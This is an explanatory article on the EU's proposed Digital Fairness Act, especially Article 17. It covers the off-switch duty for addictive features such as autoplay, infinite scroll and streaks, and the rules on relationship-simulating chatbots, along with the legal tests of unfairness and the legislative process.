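# The EU's proposed rules on addictive social media features and AI chatbots

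## The proposal and how it came about

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a consumer-protection regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed on 11 November 2026. It would set common rules for how businesses may treat consumers in the EU's 27 member states. Article 17 covers features of digital services that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as videos that start by themselves and feeds that never end. Companies would have to let users switch these features off. The article also covers AI systems that imitate a personal relationship in a way that encourages the user to keep interacting.

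None of this is law yet. The Commission can propose EU legislation, but the power to adopt it belongs to the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers. Neither had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog analysed the proposal in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the day after its publication. For now, businesses must follow older laws, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which the DFA would repeal and replace, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces.

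The concern is not new, but Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, meaning the numbered articles that create rights and duties. It now appears in both the DFA and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal of September 2026 on protecting children online.

On the day of publication, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, said the proposal was meant to give people "more choice and control", to let companies compete on fairer terms under less complicated rules, and to tighten enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026) states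 the goal as the same high level of protection online as offline. Kitson's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026) reports that McGrath had earlier justified the initiative with data showing that 97 percent of popular platforms use dark patterns. These are interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The figure therefore supports the DFA's ban on such interfaces, but it does not measure how many services use addictive features or how many people use them compulsively.

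### From a directive to a regulation

EU legislation takes two main forms. A directive sets a result that every member state must achieve but lets national lawmakers decide how to write it into their own statutes, a step called transposition. A regulation applies directly, without a national statute, so courts in Lisbon and Warsaw work from the same article.

The UCPD is a directive, so it exists in 27 national versions. It forbids businesses, online and offline, to treat consumers unfairly before, during or after a transaction. It contains a general ban on practices that distort consumers' economic behaviour, more specific bans on misleading and aggressive conduct, and an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

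The DFA would re-enact the substance of these rules as a regulation and add a chapter on "digital fairness" with nearly twenty new obligations, including Article 17. Because it includes the older rules, the proposal reaches well beyond the internet, and its full title refers to "the offline and digital single market". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, a 2026 paper by four legal scholars (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues), calls the short title a misnomer and suggests "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead.

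The Commission's official reason for changing the form is harmonisation. A single act would mean fewer national additions and would give binding force to interpretations that the Commission has so far published only as guidance, most recently in 2021. Sibony and colleagues give an example that matters for addictive features. Under the UCPD, a practice is unfair only if it can distort a "transactional decision", and the DFA would state expressly that continuing to use a service is such a decision. Without that clarification, a company could argue that consumer law does not protect someone who scrolls for another hour, because that person has bought nothing.

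The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog finds a more important reason for choosing a regulation in recital 5, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The Commission wants to investigate and punish some large cross-border infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and it can enforce only provisions that apply directly. On this reading, the Commission chose a regulation mainly because central enforcement requires one, and harmonisation was a secondary reason.

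The proposal's legal form is already in dispute. In mid-October 2026, before the Commission had published anything, the German government reportedly argued for amending the existing consumer directives instead of creating a new cross-sector law, and found insufficient evidence that the UCPD needed to become a regulation. This account comes from Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a repost of a Chinese news-agency story that relied on other media, so the exact terms of the German objection remain uncertain. If the Council turned the DFA back into a set of amended directives, the Commission would lose the direct applicability on which its own enforcement role depends.

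### Three proposals and many subjects

The Commission published the DFA as COM(2026) 1100, together with two companion proposals.

- COM(2026) 1110 is a directive to simplify consumer-protection rules. It would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which governs matters such as the information a seller must give and the right to withdraw from a purchase, and the ePrivacy Directive, the source of the EU's cookie rules.
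- COM(2026) 1120 is a new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation. The existing regulation of that name organises the joint work of national consumer authorities on cross-border cases.

Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission act against widespread infringements, using powers and procedures set out in the proposed cooperation regulation, COM(2026) 1120. Parliament and the Council consider each proposal separately, so they could weaken the Commission's role in Article 17 cases without amending Article 17. The DFA also leaves the rules on how services establish a user's age to the KIDS Act, which is not part of the package.

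Addictive features are a small part of the DFA. Article 10 would prohibit deceptive and manipulative interfaces in general, and an annex would ban ten specific tricks outright. Influencers would have to label each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and the brands behind the posts would have to make sure they do. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that online subscriptions would need a termination button and that a free trial could turn into a paid plan only if the consumer actively accepts. Game companies would have to show the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency and disclose the odds of paid loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents. They could not sell loot boxes to minors at all. The proposal would also restrict advertising that relies on profiling, and it would prohibit personalised prices that could be expected to harm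 a minor or a vulnerable person if the trader is reasonably sure of dealing with one. Customers would keep a right to reach a human being. The proposal also includes rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, which *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions among the provisions that deserve their own analysis. Unlike a chatbot that plays the user's friend, an agent that shops for its user does not raise the question of compulsive use.

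### From the 2023 resolution to the 2025 consultation

Parliament asked for such a law almost three years before the Commission proposed one. In a resolution of 12 December 2023, it called on the Commission to propose legislation against the addictive design of online services and to close gaps in the rules on dark patterns and similar practices. *Digital Fairness Act*, an overview by the European Parliament's research service, records this history. Such a resolution states Parliament's political position but does not oblige anyone to act.

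The idea of a Digital Fairness Act came from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in 2024, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). That year the Commission also completed its Fitness Check, a review of whether three consumer directives (the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive) were still effective. The Commission concluded that the directives remained relevant but had only partly achieved a high level of consumer protection. The causes it named included insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty and the risk that member states would adopt different rules.

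The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) summarised the problems that the review identified under five headings: dark patterns, addictive design, personalised targeting that exploits vulnerabilities, subscriptions that are hard to manage, and the practices of influencers. Addictive design meant design that pushes consumers to keep using a service or to spend more money, such as gambling-like features in video games. Chatbots had no heading of their own. In October 2025, members of Parliament backed a report on the safety of minors online that still treated chatbots separately. According to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, the report included a request to tackle addictive design, loot boxes and dark patterns in the future DFA. Its proposal for manipulative chatbots was firm enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's existing law on artificial intelligence,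 whereas Article 17 covers addictive design and chatbots together.

The Commission held a public consultation from 17 July to 24 October 2025 and published the results on 19 December. More than 7,500 participants responded. Stieffatre reports in *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* that 72% wanted new binding EU rules on dark patterns and 70% wanted them on addictive design. 78% thought that services should automatically disable addictive features such as infinite scrolling on minors' accounts, and 58% wanted these features disabled by default for everyone, with users able to turn them on. Over 70% supported measures such as showing the prices of in-game items in real money, and over 80% supported restrictions on personalised advertising.

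These percentages reflect what interested citizens and organisations told the Commission. They are a poor guide to what Europeans in general think, because anyone could take part and people with no strong view on the subject had little reason to answer. It is also unclear which respondents the 58% figure covers. Domínguez de Olazábal applies it only to those who already supported EU action on addictive design, which would leave out those who opposed any new rules. Among the respondents, consumer organisations asked for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very limited need for further regulation.

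### A year of waiting, a leak and the published text

Reports differed on when the proposal would come. Stieffatre's article of December 2025 still gave the first quarter of 2026, but the Commission's work programme for 2026 put the DFA in the fourth. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected a draft in the third or fourth quarter, with only the final impact assessment (the study of policy options, costs and benefits behind a proposal) and a summary of the consultation due in the first. The Commission made the proposal in the fourth quarter, as planned. The wait was long mainly if counted from Parliament's resolution.

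In February 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate influence in Brussels, reported that large technology companies were lobbying harder to prevent curbs on addictive design and that industry voices had dominated the Commission's discussions on the DFA, according to MLex's *Big Tech lobbies EU over planned curbs on addictive design, report shows* (2026).

Public expectations rose all the same. In a speech in Copenhagen on 12 May 2026, von der Leyen said that the DFA would target "addictive and harmful design practices", according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). She spoke of sleep deprivation, depression and self-harm, and blamed business models that treat children's attention as a commodity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Plans New Rules Targeting Addictive Design on TikTok, Meta* said that the Act would ban addictive features. Von der Leyen's quoted words contain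 no such commitment, but the newspaper's paraphrase helps to explain why some politicians later saw an off switch as a retreat.

The press obtained a draft two days before publication. On Monday 9 November the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2026), in *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova*, cited Bloomberg, which had seen the draft, as reporting that companies would have to let adults, too, switch off features that encourage excessive use. The measures would also cover AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep users talking. On the same day Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) focused on the dark patterns. The fuller account in Eastmoney lists three features from the draft besides the AI systems: autoplay, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and rewards for unbroken streaks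 of daily use.

The Commission published its proposal on Wednesday 11 November. Accounts of the leak and of the published text give the same main points: an off switch for adults, ten banned dark patterns, a maximum fine of 6% of turnover, and rules that apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

The two accounts give different examples. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" as features in the published Article 17. The Eastmoney account of the draft omits scrolling, and hers omits the unrelated notifications. Both writers were summarising a long text, so these differences are weak evidence that the Commission changed the article in the two days between the leak and publication. Her vaguer phrase about AI also does not suggest that the Commission narrowed the rule on simulated relationships.

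### What Parliament and the Council do next

The DFA now goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must approve an identical text. In Parliament, a member of the committee in charge of the proposal, called the rapporteur, drafts amendments, and the other political groups appoint their own negotiators. The committee votes, and the full chamber can confirm or change the result. In the Council, officials from the member states work through the articles, and the governments then settle a common position by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany cannot block the proposal alone, since a blocking minority normally needs at least four states.

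Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then usually work out a compromise in meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. If both institutions approve the compromise, the law enters into force after publication in the EU's Official Journal. If they fail to agree, the proposal can go to a second reading and then to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side. A proposal that fails there does not become law. Lawmakers can rewrite Article 17 at any of these stages, for instance by requiring the features to be off by default rather than just requiring an off switch, or by removing the clause on AI.

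The proposal would let the Commission add to the list of banned dark patterns by delegated act, without a new law. Delegated acts amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can object to them. Article 17 also delegates power to the Commission. Sibony and colleagues welcome the mechanism as a way to keep the rules current and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new outright ban is a "non-essential" matter that lawmakers may delegate to the Commission.

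Businesses would have 12 months from entry into force to adapt, which the blog describes as short for a law that requires companies across the consumer internet to redesign their interfaces. Goodwin estimated in November 2025 that the law could enter into force by late 2027. If that estimate holds, users would not have a right to the off switch until late 2028.

The European Consumer Organisation welcomed the proposal as a tool to give people back control of their time and money, and Euroconsumers, another consumer group, insisted on enforcement. European Digital Rights (EDRi), the digital-rights organisation where Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser, supports the bans on dark patterns but objects to leaving users to protect themselves from addictive features. In Parliament, the Social Democrats want those features off until a user explicitly consents, and Kim van Sparrentak, who will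 negotiate for the Greens, called the off switch a "historic mistake". The Belgian Christian Democrat Liesbet Sommen praised the proposal's courage but asked why the stricter approach planned for children could not apply to adults. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen defended the text as proportionate, saying that many consumers want access to these features. Sibony and the other legal scholars see valuable ideas in it but also unsettled questions about its scope and coherence. Technology companies had already opposed new rules during the consultation, long before the proposal existed.

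## When a practice is unfair to the user

To decide whether a practice is unfair under EU consumer law, a court or consumer authority applies the UCPD's legal test, which the DFA would keep. Users' dislike of a practice, or regret about the time they spent on an app, is not enough to make it unfair. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the new regulation maintains the directive's level of protection. Two decades of judgments on the directive would therefore remain a guide to the new law.

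### The general test

The UCPD's general clause bans a practice as unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to do so. An authority has to establish both conditions.

Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith in that line of business. Because the practice must be honest, an industry cannot make a trick acceptable by adopting it everywhere. The standard is harder to apply to services that compete for attention, since no settled practice determines how hard a video app may try to keep people watching. Before the proposal appeared, the European Consumer Organisation's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (BEUC, 2026) called on lawmakers to make fairness by design part of professional diligence.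 A May 2026 brief by Albert, Sax and Helberger, also titled *Digital Fairness Act*, called for a new standard of "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting its advantage in power and information over users. The Commission kept the substance of the old clause.

A practice materially distorts people's behaviour only if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not have made otherwise. The recitals of the UCPD allow incentives and ordinary marketing that affect behaviour without impairing informed choice. An honest discount, for example, changes what people buy but leaves them able to judge the offer. An authority does not have to find anyone who was affected, because a likely distortion is enough.

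The law considers how a practice affects the behaviour of the average consumer, whom the EU's Court of Justice describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Because this is a legal test rather than a statistical one, judges can decide how such a person would typically react without commissioning a survey. The description fits someone comparing products in a shop better than someone using a phone late at night, which matters for addictive features because many of them work through habit and inattention. In its 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment, about an Italian lender that sold loans together with insurance, the Court held that the definition does not rule out impairment by cognitive biases. However, it did not regard presenting the two products together as unfair in itself. BEUC has asked lawmakers to redefine the average consumer.

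Authorities can also rely on the more specific rules against misleading and aggressive practices, which do not require them to prove a lack of professional diligence. A practice is misleading if it deceives people or withholds information they need. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs their freedom of choice. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a law firm's overview, lists both sets of rules among the laws that already cover dark patterns. Like the general clause, both apply only if the practice is capable of changing a transactional decision.

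### Continued use as a transactional decision

The UCPD defines a transactional decision as any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, retain it or dispose of it, or to exercise a contractual right. A decision not to act counts too, and "product" includes digital services. The closest word in the definition to watching another free video is "retain", which more naturally describes keeping a product such as a television.

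The Court of Justice gave the term a broad meaning in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). A supermarket in Trento had advertised a laptop at a special price, but a customer who came for it found that the shop did not have it. The customer had bought nothing, so the companies involved could argue that the advertisement had not distorted any purchase. The Court held that the term covers the decision to buy and any decision directly related to it, in particular the decision to enter the shop.

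In its 2021 guidance on the UCPD, the Commission extended this reasoning to the attention economy, writing that capturing a consumer's attention can lead to transactional decisions such as continuing to scroll through a feed, viewing advertising or clicking on a link. The guidance does not bind courts, and a company could also distinguish the judgment because the shopper in Trento was on the way to a purchase, while a person scrolling through a free feed may never be close to buying anything.

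Article 3(3) of the DFA would remove that argument by classing continued use as a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues present the provision as a consolidation of existing interpretations. That is accurate for the guidance, but Article 3(3) goes further than *Trento Sviluppo* because it does not require the decision to be linked to a purchase.

### A free video app

Suppose a free app shows short videos and earns all its money from advertising. A viewer opens it to watch one ten-minute video. When it ends, another starts after three seconds, and the viewer closes the app 50 minutes later, having seen eight advertisements.

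The company is a trader because it acts for business purposes, and autoplay is a commercial practice because the definition covers conduct directly connected with the supply of a service. Both points hold even if the viewer pays nothing. Under existing law, it is uncertain whether the viewer's decision to stay after the first video is a transactional decision. Article 3(3) would make it one, even if the viewer never clicked on an advertisement.

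An authority would then have to show that autoplay caused the decision and did so by impairing the viewer's judgment. The company could measure the causal effect by turning autoplay off for a random group of users. If their average session fell from 40 minutes to 25, autoplay would evidently keep people watching. That result alone would not prove impaired judgment, since some users may enjoy not having to choose. The authority would also need other evidence, such as internal research in which users said they had meant to stop, or a design that made stopping difficult just as the next video began.

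Professional diligence would depend on similar facts. A version of the app that shows a clear countdown with a large stop button and remembers the user's choice would probably pass the general test. A version that hides the button until the next video is already playing and turns autoplay back on after every update would probably fail, because a trader acting in good faith has no reason to override a choice the user has already made.

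The example also shows how much an authority's case depends on records that only the company holds. Albert, Sax and Helberger therefore proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their designs do not exploit users. BEUC also called for adjusting the burden.

### Does this turn all engaging media into commerce?

A critic could object that Article 3(3) is too broad. If continuing to watch is a commercial decision, consumer authorities would seem to have a say in how writers and broadcasters hold an audience. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and television channels announce the next programme before the current one has finished.

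The case law on shops suggests that influencing a transactional decision is not unfair in itself. Entering a shop has counted as a transactional decision since 2013, and attractive shop windows are still lawful. A practice is unfair only if it also fails the rest of the test, and a cliffhanger passes easily because it conceals nothing and the reader can put the book down knowing what the writer is doing. Article 3(3) also covers only traders' conduct towards consumers, so it does not apply to a hobbyist's website. The memorandum likewise limits the DFA's new rules to commercial practices between businesses and consumers.

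This reply only partly answers the objection. A purchase is a distinct event, so a court can compare what the consumer bought with what they would have bought without the trick. Watching is continuous, and almost every design choice, from the colour of a button to the quality of the videos, affects how long it lasts. Whether a design is lawful under Article 3(3) therefore depends almost entirely on the line between persuasion and impairment, which the DFA leaves courts to draw case by case. The article would not make all engaging media unlawful, but companies can fairly complain about the uncertainty.

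By contrast, Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that a test built around decisions is too narrow. They say infinite scrolling, autoplay and intense personalisation gradually shape people's behaviour and goals, and that rules aimed at individual decisions cannot capture this effect. A viewer who watches 200 clips in a row may make 200 trivial decisions, none of which looks distorted. Their brief predates the proposal, but Article 3(3) only partly addresses their objection, because it adds a new kind of decision while keeping the focus on decisions. The definition of a commercial practice offers some help because it includes a "course of conduct", so an authority could assess the design of a whole session, or of several months of use, rather than each swipe separately.

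### The vulnerable consumer

Some practices seriously harm a few people but leave most unaffected. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable to it, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, the UCPD requires courts to judge the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group instead of the average consumer. A countdown that most players ignore might therefore be unfair in a game that attracts many young children.

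Article 5(3) of the DFA would change the grounds on which a consumer counts as vulnerable. The UCPD lists "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new text lists disability, age and credulity, and adds any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took the added words from the rules on aggressive practices, where they describe a trader who exploits a misfortune they know a customer has suffered, such as a recent death in the family.

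Sibony and colleagues welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not only from belonging to a group such as the elderly. Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi reads the same words as setting a higher threshold. She argues that vulnerability online is situational, since money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour. On her reading, a person in one of these states would now have to show that it was grave.

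The answer depends on which text you compare the proposal with. The new wording is wider than the article in the UCPD. It keeps age and credulity and adds grave circumstances, such as divorce, bereavement or sudden debt, which the old list did not include. The word "or" makes these circumstances an additional ground, not a condition that children or disabled people must also meet. On this comparison, Sibony and colleagues have the better reading.

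However, the Commission had already said in its 2021 guidance that vulnerability depends on context as well as on the characteristics listed in the directive, and it did not require the circumstances to be grave. A court that treated the new list as complete could reject a claim based on ordinary tiredness or loneliness that the guidance would have supported. EDRi's criticism is therefore sound as a warning about how Article 5(3) may be applied, although the guidance was never binding and the protection at risk was already uncertain. Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" creates a smaller risk of the same kind. A person with a temporary illness is infirm but not necessarily disabled, and might have to rely on the clause about grave circumstances. Lawmakers could meet both concerns by deleting the reference to gravity or by stating that the list gives only examples.

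A rule about identifiable groups is also hard to apply to personal circumstances such as grief or debt, which are often temporary. A consumer may be able to rely on the company's own data. BEUC describes commercial profiles that sort people under keywords such as "eating disorder" or "fragile senior". A trader that has put its users into such a group can hardly argue that nobody could identify the group or foresee its reaction.

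Vulnerable users will have to rely largely on the general clause for protection, because the DFA's specific rules on vulnerability are modest. According to the blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal omits it. Article 13, on personalised prices, protects a vulnerable adult only if the trader knows of the vulnerability with reasonable certainty, and it does not require the trader to collect more data to find out.

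### Manipulative interfaces and the ten dark patterns

Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in any other way likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording follows the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with a website or an app, not only to online platforms.

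The quoted wording leaves out professional diligence, so an authority that can show a likely distortion of behaviour would not also have to prove that the company fell below the standards of an honest trader. In principle, this makes Article 10(1) easier to enforce than the general clause. But "deceive" and "manipulate" still require judgment. A company could argue that an interface manipulates people only if it impairs their ability to decide, which would bring back most of the old debate.

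Article 10(2) avoids that debate for ten specific practices. It refers to a new Part III of Annex I, the blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority has to prove only that the trader used the practice, and it can leave the average consumer and transactional decisions aside. News and advocacy accounts of the list identify at least five entries:

- false claims that a product is almost sold out, which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports from the Commission's announcement;
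- extras that the trader has ticked in advance, so that the customer pays for them unless they notice and remove them;
- nagging, for instance through pop-ups that repeatedly press people to reverse a decision they have made;
- fake notifications;
- refusal mechanisms that the trader has deliberately made complicated.

Stanciuc names the pre-ticked extras and the nagging pop-ups, and Domínguez de Olazábal names the fake notifications and the complicated refusals. Euronews also listed free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions among the traps in the leaked draft. The published proposal has a separate rule on such trials, so they may not be among the ten.

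Most of these tricks get users to buy something or give consent at a single moment, and have little to do with compulsive use. Fake notifications and nagging are the exceptions, because they can also bring people back to an app or keep them in it. A message announcing activity that never took place would be unlawful on every service, whether or not users could turn such messages off. A truthful message sent at a tempting moment would not be on the list, so an authority would have to assess it under other provisions.

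Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design. In her view, a blacklist would set clear boundaries where complex assessments of unfairness have failed to stop the practices from spreading. Article 5(4)(c) extends this advantage to the rest of the DFA's chapter on digital fairness by making any breach of that chapter unfair in itself. If a company offered no off switch for a feature covered by Article 17, it would be acting unfairly, and an authority would not have to assess diligence or distortion. The table compares what an authority would have to prove under each rule.

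| Rule | Lack of professional diligence | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| General clause | Yes | Actual or likely distortion of a transactional decision |
| Misleading and aggressive practices | No | Actual or likely change in a transactional decision |
| Manipulative interfaces, Article 10(1) | No | Likely deception, manipulation or material distortion |
| Blacklisted dark patterns | No | None |
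| Missing off switch, Article 17 | No | None beyond showing that the article covers the feature |

### Whether an off switch is a defence

Under Article 5(4)(c), a company's practice is unfair if it breaks the digital chapter, but complying with Article 17 does not make a practice fair. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features covered by Article 17 could already be unlawful under the general clause or Article 10 even when users can opt out, and she warns that the opt-out must not become "a convenient defense for manipulation".

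Companies could reasonably argue that complying with Article 17 should be a defence. Lawyers generally prefer a specific rule to a general one when both cover the same facts, and Article 17 specifically requires a switch for features that encourage compulsive use. The Commission considered keeping these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea. If a court held that autoplay was unlawful simply because it encourages people to keep watching, Article 17 would have no purpose, because companies could not offer the features that the switch is meant to control.

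The argument is much weaker when the complaint is about how a company has built the feature. An app could hide the switch behind six menus or mislead users about the consequences of using it. Article 29 prohibits any conduct, expressly including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter. An app that asked users every evening whether they wanted autoplay back would come close to the blacklisted practice of nagging. In these cases the company would break a rule other than Article 17, and offering a switch would not help it.

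A feature can fall between these situations if it works as advertised and has a switch that is easy to find, but still keeps many people online much longer than they intended. The switch would be one of the facts in the assessment. A court might reason that a reasonably observant person who knows about the switch and leaves it alone has made a free choice. It might also follow *Compass Banca* and accept that habit or inertia can prevent even an average consumer from using the switch. The second argument would be stronger for a vulnerable group, particularly if the company's own data showed that the heaviest users rarely touched the switch.

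The proposed text supports EDRi's position that an off switch is not a complete defence, but a challenge to the mere existence of a feature would probably fail if the company offered a fair way to disable it. Parliament and the Council could reduce the uncertainty by stating that Article 17 applies without prejudice to Articles 5 and 10. This would protect users against manipulative versions of a feature. It would also expose companies to claims even when they had followed the specific rule for a feature, so industry would have reason to ask for the opposite wording.

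### How far the Commission could extend the lists

Designers can invent new tricks faster than legislators can blacklist them. Parliament and the Council adopted the UCPD in 2005 and did not add anything to its blacklist until 2019. National parliaments could not extend the list themselves, because the directive fully harmonises the field. In 2009, for example, the Court of Justice held that Belgium could not keep its general ban on combined offers, which were not on the EU list. Articles 10(3) and 17 of the DFA would allow a faster response through delegated acts.

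Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to non-essential elements of a law and requires the legislature to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. Parliament or the Council may reserve the right to revoke that power. In a 2012 case about the surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice explained that an element is essential if it requires political choices that only the legislature can make, for instance because conflicting interests must be weighed. Serious interference with fundamental rights can also require the legislature's involvement.

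Some additions to the list of dark patterns would easily pass this test. If traders replaced fake notifications with a fake sign that a friend was typing, the Commission could add the new version, because Parliament and the Council would already have decided that interfaces must not deceive people. The delegated act would specify an existing prohibition, and authorities would not have to prove each case.

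Adding a feature such as infinite scrolling to the blacklist would be much harder to defend. Many people like infinite scrolling, it need not deceive anyone, and the legislature would already have addressed the conflict between enjoyment and compulsion by requiring an off switch in Article 17. The Commission would be replacing that requirement with a ban, and a company that asked the EU courts to annul the act would have a good chance of success. The same objection would apply if the Commission used its power under Article 17 to require features to be off by default. Extending the existing off-switch duty to a newly invented feature would be safer, provided that the feature encourages compulsive or excessive use within the meaning of the article.

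Sibony and colleagues propose moving both powers into Article 5 so that they also cover offline practices. This would close an odd gap, in which the Commission could react quickly to a trick on a website but not to the same trick in a shop. It would also make the legal limit on the Commission's powers more important. Article 10 at least requires the Commission's additions to involve deceptive or manipulative design. A power over the entire blacklist would need an equally clear criterion, because "unfair" alone would leave the Commission to make many of the choices that the treaty reserves for Parliament and the Council.

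## What counts as an addictive design feature

Companies owe users an off switch only for features that Article 17 covers. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the published text concerns features that can encourage "compulsive or excessive use" and mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc paraphrases the general test as whether features are "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use".

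The definition therefore seems to combine a general test with a list of features, and many cases would depend on how the two relate. If the list is binding, autoplay always counts as an addictive design feature, and a company cannot argue that its version is harmless. If the list only gives examples, an authority must also show that the company's version meets the general test. There is some evidence for each reading, but neither piece is conclusive. Domínguez de Olazábal introduces the features with "such as", which suggests examples. Sibony and colleagues, however, describe the Commission's delegated power under Article 17 as a power to update the rules, which suggests a binding list, because a list of examples would hardly need updating if the general test already covered new features.

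### Purpose, likely effect or actual effect

According to Stanciuc, Article 17 covers a feature if the company designed it to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. An authority would therefore not have to show that anyone had actually used the service compulsively.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, describes the test differently. In a statement the day after publication, ITIF (2026) referred to features "leading to" compulsive or excessive use. That sounds like a test of actual effect, which would be much harder for an authority to meet. Stanciuc's version is more plausible because it resembles the general clause on unfair practices, under which a likely distortion is enough, and because ITIF was attacking the definition rather than explaining it.

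Companies leave a good deal of evidence about why they design features as they do. Suppose a video app tests two versions of its feed and keeps the one that produces longer sessions. Its records prove that the company wanted people to stay longer, but the company can reply that users stayed because the videos were better. An authority would need more specific evidence, such as a memo proposing to hide the clock because users who saw the time tended to leave.

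Without such a memo, the authority could argue that the effect was foreseeable. A company could not defend itself by refusing to study its users, because the test would be what a reasonable trader would have expected. Actual effects would still matter as evidence. Once a company's own figures show that many people keep trying and failing to cut down, it can no longer claim that it did not foresee the effect.

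It is less clear how many people a feature must affect. If 3% of an app's users watch compulsively and the rest stop when they please, the company could say that the feature encourages ordinary use and that the problem lies with a few users. An authority could answer that the company foresaw the compulsive use. The general clause addresses this through its rule on vulnerable groups, and lawmakers could add a similar rule to Article 17.

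### Services and traders within the article

Stanciuc reports that the DFA would apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. An American or Chinese app with European users would have to comply.

Article 17 also covers services other than social media. Neto (2026), in *Strava e Duolingo*, reports that users could switch off the daily streaks in apps such as Strava, which records runs and bicycle rides. Tips' *EU-Kommission plant strengere Regeln für Duolingo, Strava, Ticketmaster und Co*, an Austrian news report, names the language-learning app Duolingo among the services the new rules could affect. The test is the same for apps that charge a subscription instead of selling advertising space. They also have a commercial reason to encourage frequent use, because people who stop opening an app tend to cancel their subscription.

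Article 17 may also apply to small companies. Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the DSA's duty to protect minors exempts micro and small enterprises. The UCPD has no such exemption, and if Article 17 follows it, even a start-up with two employees would have to let users turn off its streak counter.

It is harder to say whether public bodies are traders. In its 2013 *BKK Mobil Oil* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a German public health insurer was a trader under the UCPD even though it performed a task in the public interest. A public broadcaster with a streaming app could therefore also be a trader, at least where it competes with commercial services for viewers.

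Features that encourage people to spend money rather than time mostly fall under other articles. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog groups the rules on virtual currencies and other in-game purchases under "spending-maximising practices". Article 17 is therefore narrower than the Commission's 2024 Fitness Check, which counted pushing consumers to spend more as part of addictive design.

### How the features are meant to prolong use

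Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, so the viewer no longer has to choose another video to keep watching. It also shortens the break between videos, when people look at the time or notice that they are tired, to a few seconds.

Endless scrolling removes a similar stopping point. Older websites divided long lists into pages, so readers had to click to see more. An endless feed loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom, and it has no last page. In its preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA, the Commission said that the app "rewards" users with new content as they scroll and can push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

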